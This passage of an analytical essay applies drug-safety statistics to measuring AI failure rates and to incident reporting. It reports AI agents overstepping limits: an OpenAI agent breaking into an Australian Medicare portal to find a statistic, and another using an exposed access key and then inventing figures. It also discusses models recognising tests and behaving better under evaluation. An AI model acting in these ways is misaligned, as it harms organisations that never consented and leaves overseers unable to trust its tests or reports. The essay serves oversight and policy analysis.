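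Beta distributions also give no weight to a rate of exactly zero, so they cannot support the conclusion that a system does not fail, but the comparison with a system that never fails can. For a language model that picks words at random, "never fails" is probably too strong for most failures, and "fails too rarely to matter" is more accurate.

A deliberately pessimistic figure can mislead too. The newborn daughter of one of the three statisticians was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affected about 1 baby in 250,000. If the false-positive rate was at its rule-of-three ceiling, 3 in 13,000, the chance that she had the disorder was only about 2%. If the rate was zero, she certainly had it. The statisticians' prior for the rate, based on what experts knew about the test, gave a 5.3% chance. Using the ceiling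 made a real alarm easier to dismiss, and using a similar ceiling to judge the first alert from an AI monitoring system would have the same effect.

### What one version's record shows about the next

A drug contains the same molecule years after approval as it did in the trials, so evidence about the molecule keeps its value even if doctors use the drug differently, as they did when they prescribed bromfenac for longer than the FDA had approved. Developers, however, may retrain a language model several times a year, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

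Suppose that after a long clean record the probability that a version has a certain flaw is f, and that an update introduces the flaw with probability u if it was absent. If updates never remove the flaw, the new version has it with probability

f + (1 − f)u

With the 4.7% from the table above and a 5% chance (u) that the update introduces the flaw, the new version has a 9.5% chance of having it. Even if the old version certainly lacked the flaw, the new version's chance would be 5%, so no record for the old version can bring that chance below u.

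In OpenAI's replay study, more than half the categories of misbehaviour changed markedly in frequency between two ChatGPT models, which gives some idea of how much an update can change. But the study measured known faults, and new ones may be less common. The value of u should also be smaller for a minor correction than for a model trained from scratch. A developer could estimate u by counting how many past updates introduced a fault that somebody later found, but outsiders would need the developer's records.

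New tools have a larger effect. If the old version could only write text and the new one can browse the internet and run commands, the old record contains no uses in which the model had these abilities, so it does not change the odds of a flaw that depends on them. In this respect, connecting a model to a tool is like adding gemfibrozil to cerivastatin, and the combination needs to be tested.

Users also change over time as they learn what a model can do and bring it harder or riskier tasks. Jones and colleagues note that data from a small early release can partly correct for a mismatch between test prompts and real ones, but not for changes over time. A developer could keep a separate count of use for each combination of model, tools and safeguards. Most of these counts would be much smaller than the figures for total use.

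### Models that recognise a test

A liver reacts to troglitazone the same way inside a trial and outside it, although trial patients may take their pills more regularly and their doctors watch them more closely. With a language model, however, the prompt itself may reveal that it is a test. If the model then behaves better than it would in real use, the test results do not carry over.

In 2025, researchers showed several leading models transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked which were which. The best models did much better than chance, though not quite as well as people. Newer models may do better.

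A model may recognise a test without behaving differently, so the finding does not make all test results worthless. In the worst case, the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises a fraction r of n tests, only n(1 − r) of them provide evidence about real use. If 10,000 tests produce no failures and r is 0.9, only 1,000 of them count, and the ceiling on the failure rate rises from 1 in 3,333 to 1 in 333. If r is 1, the results are consistent with any failure rate in real use. Adding tests of the same kind lowers the ceiling only to the extent that the model fails to recognise them.

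Even this count may be too generous. Prompts about extreme harms tend to look artificial, so a model may recognise nearly all of them as tests but miss many of those about mild harms. The remaining 1,000 tests would then provide little evidence about extreme harms. Replaying real conversations helps. Developers can also run plainly artificial and realistic versions of the same task, and treat a higher failure rate in the realistic version as a warning.

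### Cheap tests and complete logs

AI developers are better placed than drug companies in several respects. Angell and colleagues collected about 46 times as many answers from each model as there were infants in the four-year RotaTeq trial.

Developers can also create any condition they suspect is dangerous. A drug company may find it unethical to give patients a combination it suspects is dangerous, while an AI developer can usually try a dangerous prompt safely in an isolated system. But because these tests are easy to run, developers are encouraged to generate thousands of variations on a few ideas, which the effective-sample-size formula discounts heavily.

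Logs are the most important advantage. Unlike a regulator that relies on spontaneous reports, a company that runs a model on its own computers can store every exchange and count exposures exactly. When it learns of a new kind of failure, it can search old records for cases that nobody noticed at the time.

A complete log helps only once somebody knows what to look for and pays for the search. After its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI began searching the records of earlier training and testing for other affected organisations. According to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*, the review covers about 50 petabytes of data and will probably take months. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) puts the cost at more than US$500,000 a day, so three months would cost over US$45 million.

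According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian parliament that the company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no breaches like OpenAI's of Australian government websites. If 300 million transcripts contained no case and the search would have caught every one, the rule of three would put the rate below 1 in 100 million. But a transcript could not have contained a breach if the agent had no reason to visit such a website, and Orr's figure does not show how many transcripts remain once those are excluded.

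Some exposures leave no log with the developer. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, without the developer knowing how many people use it or what goes wrong. Even a complete log ends with the model's last action, so it cannot show whether a user followed bad advice. It shows the model's effects on someone else's computer only if that computer's replies reveal them.

### The agent in the Medicare portal

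In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes it as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The harm was modest, and OpenAI found no evidence that anyone's medical records had been accessed. The case is useful mainly because emails later tabled in parliament show when each party learned of it.

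The agent was running an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release, without the full safeguards of its public products. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, quotes the company's account. During training, OpenAI gives its models research questions so that they learn to find and analyse public information. In this case the question was how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The agent had difficulty finding the figure, discovered a way into the non-public part of the portal, and searched its files and source code for the answer.

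Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the sequence of events in Australian time. Some accounts date the breach to 18 June, the date in the United States at the time.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the breach internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
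| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials know | 92 |
| 24 September | News of the breach becomes public in Australia | 97 |

More than half the delay came before OpenAI knew about the breach. The breach was logged from the first day, but nobody searched the log until the Hugging Face attack gave the company a reason to. OpenAI then took another four weeks to write to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told the parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and contacted their technical counterparts.

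Services Australia had not noticed the intrusion. According to Information Age, the inquiry heard that the breach might not have been discovered without OpenAI's email. Spontaneous reporting depends on someone connected with the injured party suspecting the product. Parents and doctors could see that an infant was seriously ill after RotaShield, but Services Australia saw nothing unusual in its web traffic, so it had nothing to report. For harms like this, the developer may be the only one able to report them.

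OpenAI had seen a milder version of the behaviour before June. In September it published a set of incidents of unexpected model behaviour. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists one discovered on 25 May, 25 days before the Medicare breach. A model that could not find earnings figures for a California county used an exposed access key without permission, then invented the figures. In both cases an agent failed to find a statistic and took access nobody had given it. The first case resembles a raised liver enzyme in a drug trial. It would have justified testing agents on questions whose answers were not publicly available, though one incident gives no rate and is too little to call a forecast of the second.

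Such a test could have been small. Information Age reports that OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and the company has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity. Two billion runs and 100 organisations would mean one organisation for every 20 million runs, far too rare for an ordinary evaluation to catch. Both numbers are rough, since the review is unfinished and several runs may have affected the same organisation. The rate must have been higher, perhaps much higher, among runs in which the agent had live internet access and could not find its answer, but OpenAI has not published that rate.

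The breach happened during testing, which is supposed to reveal dangers before release. Volunteers in a drug trial accept some risk, and the drug rarely reaches anyone else, but OpenAI's agent harmed an organisation that had not agreed to take part. Training and evaluation runs with live internet access should therefore count as exposures.

OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologised for the access and for the response. The company has since blocked some live internet access and begun monitoring training runs in real time. KBC reports that Kwon told the inquiry this had let the company alert New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. If so, monitoring cut the delay from twelve weeks to two days, though this is one case and the evidence comes from the company.

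### Who has to report AI failures

No Australian law required OpenAI to report the breach. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they decide for themselves whether to make such reports and would welcome a legal duty to do so, according to *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí*, an article by the Czech news channel ČT24. Other places have already passed such laws. The table shows the legal position at the end of 2026.

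| Place | Who must report | Main deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union, AI Act | Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| European Union, AI Act | Makers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring | 15 days, less for deaths and widespread harm | With the high-risk rules, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
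| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of the most powerful models | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Australia | Nobody yet | None | Bill planned for 2027 |

OpenAI took at least 29 days to report the Medicare breach after documenting it, about twice the limit in California's law. That law probably would not have applied, because its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has caused harm. The EU's definition of a serious incident also centres on severe consequences. An incident in which an agent enters a government server and copies statistics may meet neither definition.

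Drug law sets a lower threshold. American drug companies must send the FDA any report of a serious, unexpected adverse event within 15 days, whether or not they think the drug caused it. The AI laws generally require a report only when there is a link between the system and the harm. That spares regulators many coincidental reports, but it also excludes the unexplained cases in which investigators first see a pattern. Five infants with bowel obstructions in the RotaShield trials would not have counted under such a rule, because nobody could show that the vaccine was responsible.

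Australia may set a broader trigger for reporting. On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review. The third, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is that the government consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". Under that wording, a company might have to report an agent that used a stray access key even if nobody was harmed. However, the government is only asked to consider such a rule, and it did not publish the review's findings. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that ministers plan a new regulator, significant penalties and a duty to notify incidents "rapidly".

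A short deadline means early reports will contain mistakes. OpenAI said in an email on 10 September that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but in a statement on 28 September it listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Drug regulators accept incomplete first reports and require companies to follow them up, and an AI law could do the same.

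Voluntary disclosure gives some of the same information in the meantime. OpenAI's September framework commits it to publishing incidents even before it has fully corrected the behaviour. But the company chooses which incidents to publish, so a change in the number published could reflect a change in the models or in how it chooses. To turn reports into rates, a regulator would also need to know how many runs took place, with which tools and under which safeguards. AI developers already have this information in their logs.
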